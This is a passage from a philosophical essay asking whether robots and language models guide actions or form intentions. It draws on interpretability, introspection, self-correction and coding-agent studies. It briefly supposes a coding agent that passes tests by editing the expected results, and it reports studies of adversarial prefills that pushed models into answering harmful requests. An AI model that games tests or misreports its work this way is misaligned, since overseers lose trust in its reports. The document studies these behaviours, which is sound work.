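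Using new images more often can make a robot perform worse. In *REACT* (2026), a robot that executed all 50 commands in each chunk succeeded in 37% of simulated trials in uncluttered conditions, while one that executed only the first 10 before replanning succeeded in 34%. On real robots, the same change reduced success from 59% to 36%. *REACT* attributes this to the fact that each new chunk may begin a different way of doing the task, so a robot that replans often can switch between strategies without completing any of them. Both simulated robots did far worse when the scenes varied at random, succeeding in 11% and 9% of trials. By Shepherd's measure, neither had much control across this wider range of circumstances, and more frequent feedback did not increase it.

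Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) that long open-loop stretches mostly make up for poor memory. People demonstrating a task to a robot remember what they have just done, but most robot models receive only the last one or two images. If a person pauses before lifting a cup, for example, a robot that learns from the demonstration but can't remember how long it has been still may pause again after every new image. Executing a long chunk gets the robot through the pause. Li and colleagues saw something similar in a model that barely moved at the start of each chunk. If it replanned too soon, it kept repeating the slow start.

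To test their explanation, Zeng and colleagues trained models on demonstrations by automated experts whose choices depended only on the current scene. The models then generally did best when they used a new image after every command. Models with a long enough memory also did best when they replanned most often. If this holds more widely, robots often act open-loop for long stretches to compensate for a weakness in the model, whereas a dart player's release is open-loop because nerve signals are too slow to guide it.

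Long chunks can also work well up to a point. *When to Switch* (2026) describes a method for executing more of each chunk. It succeeded 34% of the time with 10 commands and 33% with 20, compared with 25% for an ordinary model that executed 5. With 40, its success rate fell slightly below the ordinary model's, probably because errors accumulate during the open-loop stretch, according to the paper.

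### An open stretch inside a closed loop

A driver who blinks has no visual feedback for a few tenths of a second, but we would still say that he is guiding the car. We would not say so if he closed his eyes for ten seconds on a busy road. Whether he is guiding it depends on how much can go wrong before he looks again and whether he could still correct it. Likewise, a robot that takes a new image every half second can guide its arm towards a cube on a slow belt, but it might be unable to if the belt ran five times as fast.

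Feedback after a stretch of movement can make up for its absence during the stretch only if errors can still be corrected. In the tests by Black and colleagues, most tasks allowed the robot to try again until time ran out, so a bad chunk of actions often lost it only a few seconds. Lighting a candle with a match allowed no second attempt, so a later image could reveal a mistake but not help to correct it.

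The loop also has properties that a stretch inside it can lack. If somebody changes the instruction from the red cube to the blue one just after the robot has begun a chunk, the arm in the standard arrangement keeps moving towards the red cube for up to half a second. The instruction guides and sustains the arm's movement over the whole task, but not during that half second. G.O., by contrast, could presumably stop a slow thumb movement when he no longer wanted to make it.

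If a tester moves the cube halfway through a chunk, the arm can't adjust, because no new information reaches it until the next chunk. This shows that the stretch is open-loop, but not that it isn't an action, since a dart player's release would fail the same test. The tester can learn more by changing things before the stretch begins. If a different instruction or cube position would have led to a suitably different chunk, the stretch is sensitive to the goal and the scene. If similar chunks succeed across many arrangements of the cubes, the stretch has the kind of reliability that Shepherd describes. To find out whether the arm is ready to correct its movement, the tester has to look at the next chunk, when new images can make a difference.

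## A planned rhyme: what a single completion does as it writes

A robot running a one-second chunk of commands gets no feedback about its arm until the model processes a new image. A language model writing a completion also gets no feedback from the outside world, but each token it writes becomes input for the next.

### What comes back to the model

Suppose a user asks a model for a letter that will persuade a landlord to fix a boiler. As the model writes, it can build on what the letter already says, such as the boiler's age, but it cannot respond to the landlord's reaction, because the landlord has not read the letter yet.

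Whether the completion is open-loop therefore depends on what we count as its output. The loop is closed if the output is the text, because the model takes in everything written so far at each step, but it is open throughout if the output is a mended boiler.

The text that returns to the language model as input is real feedback, unlike a forward model's prediction, because the software sometimes picks an unlikely token and the next step starts from the token it actually picked. This feedback is exact and arrives immediately, whereas feedback from a person's arm takes tens of milliseconds.

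The model can't correct an error as readily as an arm can swing back after drifting, because in ordinary text generation it can't delete a token. It can only compensate for a bad token with later ones. This is easy in a page of working, where it can write that the last step was wrong, and nearly impossible when the bad token is the final word of a poem.

### The carrot and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, as it wrote poetry. They asked it for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". With the most likely token chosen at each step, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

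There are two ways to write such a line. A writer can improvise, putting down sensible words and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or can choose the rhyme first and write towards it. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says its researchers had guessed that the model did without much forethought. They tested the guess in three steps:

1. They trained a second, more readable model to imitate part of Haiku's internal calculations. Its units, called features, often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as rabbits or comparisons.
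2. They traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit".
3. They strengthened or suppressed those features in Haiku itself and looked at what it wrote.

Important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote that the man's hunger was "a powerful habit", without the comparison.

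In a random sample of 25 poems, they also injected features at the line break for "rabbit" or "green", words the model had not been planning to use. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a line about the moon's gentle light, it had originally written about "the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote about light on a lone white rabbit's path.

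Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also say that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from these successes. So the experiment shows that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

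### Other models, other ways to rhyme

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Haiku, because Anthropic does not publish the model's internals. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, therefore tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal state at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's state at a single token at the end of a new first line. In nearly all the models, this produced the new rhyme about as reliably as the model normally rhymed. After a first line ending in "wing", one model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it ended the same line with "bathed in a golden light".

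Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of a line prepares for its ending. They deleted the first line, which set the rhyme, and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. The new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance.

Other studies found less planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features that favoured "habit" had no effect until the last word. The same model did plan in some programming tasks. Asked to sort pairs by their second item, it wrote a comma partly because it would need a "1" later to refer to that item. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", it closed the bracket instead, and the program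 failed.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning: the model's representation of a planned word must cause that word to appear and also shape the words before it so that it fits. They had Qwen-3 models of different sizes complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer "accountant" calls for "an". The model with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" over 80% of the time in such cases, whereas the smallest models always wrote "a". In couplets, however, the rhyme had little influence on how even the larger models began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that track the approaching line ending led the model to retrieve the sound it needed from the first line. Steering towards a new rhyme also changed some of the earlier words, but the changed words did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than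 the original words did.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, help to explain why the results differ. In the larger models they tested, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B followed the replacement, in up to 63% of attempts, which suggests that it uses a rhyme chosen before the line begins. The replacement had little effect on any other model, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models kept drawing on the last word of the first line, apparently looking back at it when the rhyme was due.

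### Does the planned word do an intention's work?

The planned word is several tokens away when the line begins, but that doesn't make it the object of a distal intention, because the model starts writing the line that leads to it at once. Similarly, a woman who intends to pick up a cup now must first move her arm. The more interesting question is whether the state at the line break has the functions Mele assigns to a proximal intention.

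The planned word initiates very little. The user's request and the software start the writing, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model still wrote a line. The planned word is like the choice of button made by someone who has agreed to press one of two when a bell rings. Her choice settles which button she presses, but it isn't what gets her to press one.

There is better evidence for sustaining, although the state doesn't last in the way a person's intention seems to. In Haiku, the planning features were active only at the line break, and steering at any other token had no effect on the final word. But the internal states a model computes for each token remain as a fixed record that it can use when computing later tokens. In one Gemma model, Maar and colleagues found two components that drew information from the end of the first line at every token of the second, though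 that information mattered only at some points, usually late in the line.

Maar and colleagues also changed what those two components fetched partway through a line. One model had written "And stood for years, enduring" and was about to add "every trick". When the components fetched a different rhyme, it favoured "sun and rain" instead. The change reversed the model's preference in three of the four couplets they tried. The record was therefore still affecting the line after it had begun, which is what sustaining requires. But as the line goes on, the model can only give the record more or less weight, not revise it the way a poet might change her mind about a rhyme.

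The planned word works best as a guide. When researchers changed only which word was represented, the model wrote a different line to suit it. Lindsey and colleagues count as a success for "rabbit" a line that ends in "hare", so the injected features seem to have carried meaning as well as spelling. The model also followed the planted word "green", although it does not rhyme with "light", so whatever steered the model toward the word was not also making the couplet rhyme.

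### A forecast that brings itself about

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the model intends anything. Developers train language models to predict the next token, and anticipating later words can improve that prediction. If people who write about grabbing carrots tend to end the next line with "rabbit", then anticipating "rabbit" helps to predict the earlier word "like". The sceptic can therefore treat the planned word as part of a prediction about what people would write.

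The weakest evidence for planning is that a classifier can read a model's future tokens from its internal state. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a classifier could do this for a model that always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model would be planning nothing. Ma and Rui found models that encoded the rhyme at the line break but did not use it.

The sceptic has more trouble with Haiku and Gemma-3-27B. Unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather, the model's forecast of its own line helps to produce that line, and changing the forecast changes what the model writes. On a functional view of the mind, a state is an intention because of what it does, so it doesn't matter that this one came from training on prediction.

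Even on the functional view, the model's plan at the line break in the carrot poem lacks one feature of an intention. Mele holds that intentions also end reasoning about what to do, but "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at that point, so the model seems not to have chosen between them. It may settle on one as it writes, since "habit" fits poorly in a line that already contains "like a starving". In that case, the words already written help fix the choice, as an intention does in a person.

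Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why planning might be inconsistent. During ordinary training, the model is given the correct next token whatever it would have written, so it is penalized little for failing to plan for "an". Training in which a model must continue from its own earlier words may create more pressure to plan. Planning also increased with size among the Qwen-3 models, and all the models in these studies are much less capable than the strongest current ones, so the negative results are weak evidence about whether the strongest models plan.

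### Changing course in mid-text

A couplet leaves hardly any room for correction. Reasoning models have much more, because developers train them to write out long working before an answer, and this working often contains remarks such as "wait" or "let me check". The working is all within one completion, so it is a good place to look for the readiness to correct that Frankfurt describes.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, disturbed nine open reasoning models at five points in their working. They used 600 maths problems that all nine had already solved, along with science and logic problems, and tried seven kinds of disturbance, including random characters, a paragraph of Wikipedia, a false mathematical fact and a wrong step. The models mostly recovered and reached the right answer. Larger models did better, and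 early disturbances did more harm. With such varied disturbances, it is unlikely that they were cancelling themselves out, like the gust that blows a car back into its lane. Rewording the working so that it kept its content but lost its expressions of doubt made the models less accurate, which suggests that the doubts were helping.

Models without this training are much less ready to correct themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The "blind spot" is one minus the success rate on the model's own mistakes divided by the success rate on the user's, so a model that corrects 45% of its own mistakes and 90% of the user's has a blind spot of 50%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that planned its rhyme, had a blind spot of 52.5%.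 Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average by 89.3%. These models were able to correct the error but not ready to do so until a tester prompted them, like a sleeping driver whose brakes work. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

A model can recover from an error without correcting it in the text. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into the working of models derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On school maths problems, these models left the error in the working but still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78% of cases, and they corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. Another model, Qwen3-4B, corrected the error openly in 42.7% of cases on the school maths problems and 81.9% on a harder set. The hidden recoveries continued when the researchers masked the question, so the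 models were not just solving the problem afresh.

Testers had planted all these errors. Models correct far fewer of the errors they make themselves:

- Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what eight reasoning models wrote after reaching a first answer to a maths problem. Over 90% of the later checks left the answer as it was, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checking raised accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points.
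- In DeepSeek-R1, checking after an answer rescued only five failures, according to *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), and all five were matters of formatting.
- When Phan and colleagues left the working alone, the models seldom gave a right answer after wrong working. Even the model that did so most often managed it in only about one in nine of the cases where its working had gone wrong.
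- Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, and they caught between 4.3% and 10.8%.

A model's readiness to correct errors can be real even if it corrects planted errors more often than its own. Testers plant errors in problems that the model can solve, whereas its own errors tend to come where it lacks the knowledge to do better. Similarly, an alert driver won't turn back from a wrong turning if he took it because his map is wrong.

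Kang and colleagues also counted only what happened after a first complete answer, so they missed any correction made before it. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, looked at whole responses from 15 small open models and found self-correction in about 21 to 55% of responses from reasoning models, compared with 3 to 15% from the others. On a set of maths problems, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of the responses that contained some failure of reasoning, compared with 17.8% for the others. On a logic test, reasoning models did worse, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%. Reasoning models also expressed doubt far more often, but responses that expressed doubt were more often wrong. To separate correction from the difficulty of the question, Nyandwi and colleagues had one model attempt each of 250 maths problems eight times. In its reasoning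 mode, the model was 27 percentage points more accurate on the same question when its attempt included a self-correction.

### Three provisional verdicts

A reasoning model's completion meets Frankfurt's condition for guidance of the text it is writing, at least on problems within the model's ability. It corrects several unrelated kinds of disturbance, and it can do so because it can always write more. Other models often fail the condition because they aren't ready to make such corrections. During a completion, no model guides the effects of its text on the world, so it guides the letter to the landlord as a piece of writing but not as an act of persuasion. Whether the guidance belongs to an agent is also unsettled, since a thermostat corrects disturbances too.

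In Haiku and Gemma-3-27B, a planned rhyme guides the line and probably sustains it, but it does not start the writing, and it may be one of several candidates. It therefore meets part of Mele's account of proximal intention, over a few words. The models that go back to the first line for their rhyme have formed no such state when the second line begins, or at least none that the experiments could make them use. Claims about intention in completions therefore have to be made separately for each model, and there is much less evidence for a state that guides a whole page of text than for one that guides a line.

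Bishop's feedback clause is the easiest to satisfy. The text returns to the same network that computes the next token, and the software in between has no intentions, which makes that software more like the assistant holding the wires than Peacocke's neurophysiologist. Sensitivity holds fairly well where researchers have tested it, as when a line ended in whichever word they planted. But Bishop's definition begins with an agent who has a basic intention, and feedback can't supply one. Writing the line that leads to a planned rhyme comes close to meeting his definition if the plan is an intention, but if it is only a forecast, the definition doesn't apply, however closely the text follows it.

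## An inserted word: whether a model can tell what it meant to write

A writer can use a plan for a rhyme to guide a line of verse and then to check the finished line. Mele lists monitoring among the functions of an intention, and monitoring requires more than feedback. A woman who watches her hand move learns where it is, but to know whether the movement is going well she has to compare it with what she intended.

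A language model receives its own words as input, which gives it half of that comparison. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who led the study of planned rhymes, tested whether a model also has the other half, a record of what it was about to write.

### The word "bread"

In the experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), Claude models read a short sentence, perhaps about an old clock ticking on a wall, and had to give the first word that came to mind. The researchers filled in the answer themselves with a random word, such as "bread". Text inserted this way is called a prefill. When the researchers then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", the models usually replied, correctly, that the word was an accident.

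A model could reach this reply in two ways. It could reread the sentence, work out what it would have answered and conclude that "bread" is unlikely, as anyone with a transcript could. Or it could consult its stored internal activity from when it first read the sentence, which includes a prediction of its own answer. To find out which, Lindsey altered the stored activity:

1. Lindsey recorded the model's activity just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for a hundred other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread.
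2. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activity as it read the sentence about the clock. The text stayed the same.
3. The researchers put "bread" in the answer and asked the same question as before.

The model now accepted the word as intended more often and made up a reason why it had thought of bread. In one published example, it then backed away from this bizarre explanation. Lindsey did not count such replies as apologies.

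Lindsey tested 50 random pairs of sentence and word and used another model to judge whether each reply disowned the word. Lindsey then compared how often this happened with no added pattern, with the pattern for the inserted word, and with the pattern for an unrelated word. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often when Lindsey added the matching pattern slightly past the middle of the network's layers. Adding it later in the conversation, while the model read the question about the accident, had no similar effect.

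Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest reductions of the nine production models, and many of the others showed smaller ones. For each model, Lindsey reported the best result over every strength and layer tried, so some of the smaller reductions may be due to chance.

### What the stored activity contributes

The text was identical with and without the added pattern, so the oddness of "bread" after a sentence about a clock can't explain why the model's verdict changed. The verdict depends on what happened inside the model before the word appeared.

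It is less clear that the model was consulting an intention. The pattern may have changed what the sentence suggested, as if the clock hung in a bakery. If so, a model that worked out afresh which word the sentence suggested would also find "bread" reasonable. To check for misreading, Lindsey measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence, but a model could copy it perfectly and still associate it with bread. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between rereading the raw text and looking up a stored prediction.

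G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a related test on an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. For example, they asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but made its answer begin "Haggis is". They also told it to report whether somebody had supplied the beginning. Across five topics, the model gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 that somebody had. They then replaced the model's stored record of the request with the record of a different one, such as "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

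The reverse swap made the model disown answers it had chosen freely in all eight topics tested. A swap worked even after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it gives the verdict.

However, the swapped record contained a different question, so a model that only checked whether its answer fitted the question would have given the same verdicts, even with no record of what it had meant to write. Lindsey's original experiment is better evidence on this point because the visible request never changed.

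### A habit of apologising

An assistant trained to be polite may apologise whenever somebody asks if it made a mistake, which could inflate the rate at which models disown a planted word. All three of Lindsey's conditions used planted words, so they don't show how often a model would disown a word it had chosen. But a habit of apologising can't explain why the pattern for "bread" made a difference when an unrelated pattern didn't.

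Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked ten open models Lindsey's exact question. They first inserted an opening into each model's response that led it to answer harmful requests. Where the opening had turned a refusal into an answer, the models reported an average of 25.3% of these answers as intended. Qwen3-14B distinguished best between the two kinds of answer, reporting 12.7% of its manipulated answers and about 87% of its ordinary ones as intended.

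Much of this ability seems to come from refusal training. In six models, the researchers removed the internal direction most associated with refusal, and the difference between manipulated and ordinary answers almost vanished. Removing a random direction also reduced the difference in four of the models, though usually by less. When the planted opening was harmless and off the topic, the Qwen models no longer distinguished the two kinds of answer, whereas two Gemma models still did so at least as well as before. The wording of the question also mattered. When asked whether anyone had tampered with their response, three Qwen models almost always denied it, whether or not someone had.

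Some models, then, disown a text because it is harmful rather than because it differs from what they were going to write. "Bread" is harmless, so this is unlikely to explain Lindsey's result. It is also harder to tell what the model meant to write in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, because the researchers supplied only the opening of the harmful answer and the model wrote the rest.

### Side effects of the added pattern

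Adding a pattern to a network's activity disturbs it unnaturally and might simply make the model less sure of everything. Most of the evidence for this concerns another of Lindsey's tests, in which researchers add a pattern and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The production models made no false reports in 100 trials without a pattern.

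*Introspection or entropy?*, a post that applied this test to 14 open models, compared the question about injected thoughts with questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" On average, the added pattern pushed models towards "yes" about equally for both kinds of question. No model leaned significantly further towards "yes" when the question named the injected concept than when it named a different one. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials.

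Other replications were more favourable. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect that something was wrong, although they often misnamed the injected concept. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters detected injections even though the researchers had switched them off before asking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, attributes the ability largely to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

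The criticism applies less to the inserted-word experiment. A general disturbance should have had the same effect whichever concept Lindsey added, but the matching concept reduced apologies more than an unrelated one did, and the timing of the addition also mattered. However, outsiders can't alter the internals of Claude models, so they can't repeat the experiment on the models that gave the clearest result.

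### Somebody else's hand

People, too, can accept as their own something they didn't produce. In Nielsen's 1963 experiment, which *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* discusses, participants took somebody else's hand for their own. One explanation is that the brain compares what it sees with what its forward model predicted, and that it found no difference here.

Nielsen arranged for what people saw to match what they intended. Lindsey instead changed the model's record of what it was about to write to match the word on the page. Both manipulations led to the judgement "that was mine". Judging by such a match is sensible in ordinary life, where other people's hands rarely copy ours and nobody alters our memories.

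But a match doesn't show that the intention caused the result. In Lindsey's experiment, "bread" was in the answer because the researchers had put it there, and the added pattern played no part in putting it there. So even if that pattern were an intention, the model wouldn't have written the word intentionally under the causal theory. Mele's philosopher could also wrongly conclude that he had dropped the glass intentionally if he considered only whether it had fallen as he intended. He knows he didn't because he also felt his hand shaking.

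The result shows that some models keep a record of their earlier states that is specific enough to compare with what they wrote, and that this record influences their verdict. Monitoring, in Mele's theory, requires something like this, but it takes place during an action and can affect how the action continues. Lindsey's models made the comparison after finishing a one-word answer, and because somebody asked. The record may also be only a prediction or an association, since the task was to name whatever word came to mind.

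G. and Lindsey found a better candidate for continuous monitoring. A trained model is more certain about its next token when it wrote the text so far than when another model did. This is partly due to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, and strengthening that signal made the model less certain. But the signal doesn't seem to affect the model's explicit verdict. The researchers split the effect of their swap into a part that overlapped with signals of surprise and uncertainty and a remainder, and only the remainder changed the verdict.

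### Noticing and correcting

Longer planted texts give a model a chance to respond. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected trivial choices on which a model had a stable preference, such as between independent and blockbuster games. They planted text favouring the other option and measured whether the model returned to its usual preference and whether it said afterwards that the text wasn't its own.

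Claude Opus 4.5 disowned planted text that opposed its preference in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and it never disowned text it had written itself. Under the most favourable questioning, it recognised 95% of planted reasoning. Recognising planted text was only weakly related to resisting it. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

| Where the planted text was | Disowned it but followed it | Returned to its usual preference without disowning it |
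|---|---|---|
| The opening of its answer | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier answer in the conversation | 4% | 28% |
| Its reasoning | 11% | 25% |

The two responses also depended on different cues. When another model had reworded the planted reasoning, Claude models disowned it more often but did not consistently resist it more often. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's preference. In longer transcripts of coding work, GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim successful work as its own, while Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left behind. So models often do judge by how a text looks, which is the explanation Lindsey's second step was designed to exclude.

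Frankfurt's condition concerns correction, and a driver can correct a swerve without knowing what caused it. In some of Nielsen's trials, the other hand strayed from the line that people were trying to draw. They moved their own hands the opposite way to compensate, but still took the straying hand for their own. Opus 4.5 did something similar in the cases where it returned to its usual preference without disowning the planted text. It may have just been answering a question that was still in its context, but that would meet Frankfurt's condition if its preference, and not the planted text, explained the return.

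When the model disowned the text but followed it, it could still have changed course in the rest of its answer. Perhaps it compared the text with its own earlier states only when asked, as Llama seems to do. It may also have had no reason to object, since Wang and colleagues chose low-stakes questions. Frankfurt's driver can likewise notice a headwind and let it slow the car. Yet when the researchers asked 14 models simply to continue conversations containing replaced answers, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement.

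The model could not correct "bread" while it was answering, because the answer was one word long and the researchers had already supplied it. Disowning the word afterwards does not guide that answer, just as seeing a dart land does not guide the throw. But a model can withdraw an answer later in a conversation, so if it replaces "bread" with a better word, it is correcting the conversation as a whole. In Lindsey's experiment, the model did this only after a question that suggested something had gone wrong.

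## A coding agent that runs tests: monitoring and correcting tool use

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running programs. It can check its work while there is still time to change it, whereas a model that disowns a planted word is judging an answer it has already given.

In ReAct (2022), a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling tools. In CRITIC (2023), a model drafts an answer, checks it with a tool such as a search engine and then revises it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) describes alternating between reasoning and tool calls as standard practice since ReAct. Developers now train models to call tools directly.

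### One bug, step by step

Suppose an online shop has a function that calculates when a parcel will arrive. The function treats public holidays as working days, and the shop's owner asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent works through five steps:

1. It reads the function and edits it to skip every date on a list of holidays.
2. It runs the program's 40 tests. Each test gives the function an order date and compares the answer with the correct delivery date.
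3. The test runner, the program that carries out the tests, reports that 37 passed and 3 failed. All three failures involve orders from the last days of December.
4. The model writes that the list covers only the current year, and edits the function to load next year's list as well.
5. It runs the tests again. All 40 pass, and it tells the owner that the function now works.

The model writes the first edit before any test has run. Frankfurt requires the agent to be ready and able to fix the function if something is wrong. The edit alone can't show this, because an agent that was about to stop for good could have written the same one. Mele requires an intention to change the function now, which causes the edit and keeps working until the job is done. Bishop's sensitivity condition is the easiest to check. If the owner had asked the agent to skip Sundays instead, it would presumably have written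 an edit to do that. Bishop's definition requires no feedback at this point.

Running the tests is the kind of monitoring that Mele's theory requires, even though a separate program runs them. But the tests check the function against what their writer expected, not against what the agent intends. If the writer had put a wrong delivery date in a test, the agent might "correct" a function that already worked.

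The report of three failures becomes part of the model's input, so it reaches the same network that wrote the edit without passing through a second agent. Bishop also wanted the agent's central processes to respond to the feedback, and the second edit is such a response. The model changed how the function handles the end of the year because the failures were in December.

Frankfurt's definition adds that whatever explains the trouble must not also explain the correction. In this trace, the short holiday list explains the failures, and the failure report explains the second edit. Suppose that three tests had failed because they use a server that was down for a minute. The agent makes an irrelevant edit, the server comes back and all 40 tests pass. The server explains both the failures and their disappearance, like the gust that blows a car out of its lane and back. A tester can tell the two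 cases apart by undoing the second edit and running the tests again.

When all 40 tests pass, the agent stops, as it should if it has carried out its intention. But it could also have made all 40 pass by changing the three expected dates in the tests. An agent that did this would be correcting its work skilfully, but its goal would be to pass the tests, not to get the delivery dates right. The final result doesn't show which goal the agent had. Still, the agent seems to guide the task as a whole, since it found and corrected a fault partway through.

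### How much the tests contribute

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, analysed 7,745 public records of agents repairing bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of problems reported in open-source Python projects. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average, and the tests passed more often late in a task than early.

Lin and colleagues then compared the same agents with and without the ability to run tests, using two sets of 100 bugs called Lite and Verified. In the restricted condition, they told the agent not to run the project's tests and left out the software the project needs. The table shows how many bugs each agent repaired.

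| Agent and set of bugs | Without running tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5), Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5), Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex (GPT-5.2), Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex (GPT-5.2), Verified | 73% | 75% |

The average difference was 1.25 percentage points, and none of the individual differences was statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes tried to run tests anyway, but even when the researchers blocked the test commands, the gap on Verified was only 4 points.

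This doesn't show that the agents fail Frankfurt's condition. In 54 to 66% of cases they made one edit and never changed it, but a driver who is satisfied with the car's course needn't touch the wheel either. More worryingly, between 81 and 100% of the failed repairs had passed the agent's own checks. These agents were ready to correct a fault, but the tests they chose didn't reveal it. If none of the shop's tests had used a December order, our agent would have stopped after its first edit and reported success.

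The comparison also removes only one kind of feedback. An agent that can't run tests still reads files and sees its own edits, so it isn't working open-loop. The bugs come from well-known projects, so the fixes may have been in the models' training data. Lin and colleagues doubt that the models were just reproducing memorized fixes, since Claude Code wrote identical repairs in the two conditions in only 24% of cases, and Codex in 1%.

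Feedback made far more difference in *CheckerBench* (2026), where agents wrote programs that search other code for a particular kind of flaw. Across 300 tasks, there were 239 valid samples when agents saw the results of running their programs, 100 when the software acknowledged each run but withheld the result, and 10 when the model had a single call. The single-call version also had no tools or written guidance, so missing feedback can't fully explain its lower count. Among the flaws that the programs reported, 2 of 78 were false alarms with full feedback and 16 of 64 with the results withheld.

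Some systems predict test results instead of running the tests. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, describes one in which a language model works through a program line by line and predicts whether it will pass. On a set of short Python problems, the predictions had precision and recall above 98%. In another system, a simulated tester did about as well as a real compiler. These predictions resemble the forward model that lets a person move a thumb she can't feel. But they can be wrong when the model lacks information about the program. Without the information that the holiday list ends in December, for example, it would predict 40 passes.

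### A test runner that always reports success

Suppose the shop's test runner is broken and reports 40 passes whatever the function does. After its first edit, the agent tells the owner that the bug is fixed, and parcels ordered in late December get the wrong dates. Bishop's feedback clause, as he worded it, does not rule out this case, because a signal returns to the agent. The agent is like the patient who sees her arm only through mirrors and fake images. By Frankfurt's standard, it is ready to correct the function but not able to, unless it discovers that the runner is broken. It could discover this by breaking the function on purpose and checking whether any tests fail.

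Kraishan measured how often agents notice such problems. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems for purposes such as booking travel and managing files, and Kraishan introduced a single fault into most runs. Three kinds of fault produced an error message, because the tool timed out, disappeared or rejected an input whose name had changed. The fourth altered the tool's answer without an error message, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Another model then judged, from what the agent wrote next, whether it had treated the result as a problem.

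| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3% |
| A plausible but wrong result | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The last row measures false alarms. Compared with that rate, agents noticed wrong results more often than general suspicion would explain, but they still missed about four in ten. The misses include any problems an agent noticed but didn't write about. Telling two of the models to check every result made no difference. Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts, though they changed their next step more often. All six models are much weaker than the strongest current ones, which may notice more.

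To measure recovery, Kraishan checked whether a task ended in the same state as one of the model's own fault-free runs. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline. After a timeout, a renamed input or a wrong result, the rate was about 60%, which is within the normal variation between runs. It fell to 39.9% when a tool disappeared. Wrong results had little effect on the final state, partly because agents often only read the wrong value and reported it to the user, leaving the records correct.

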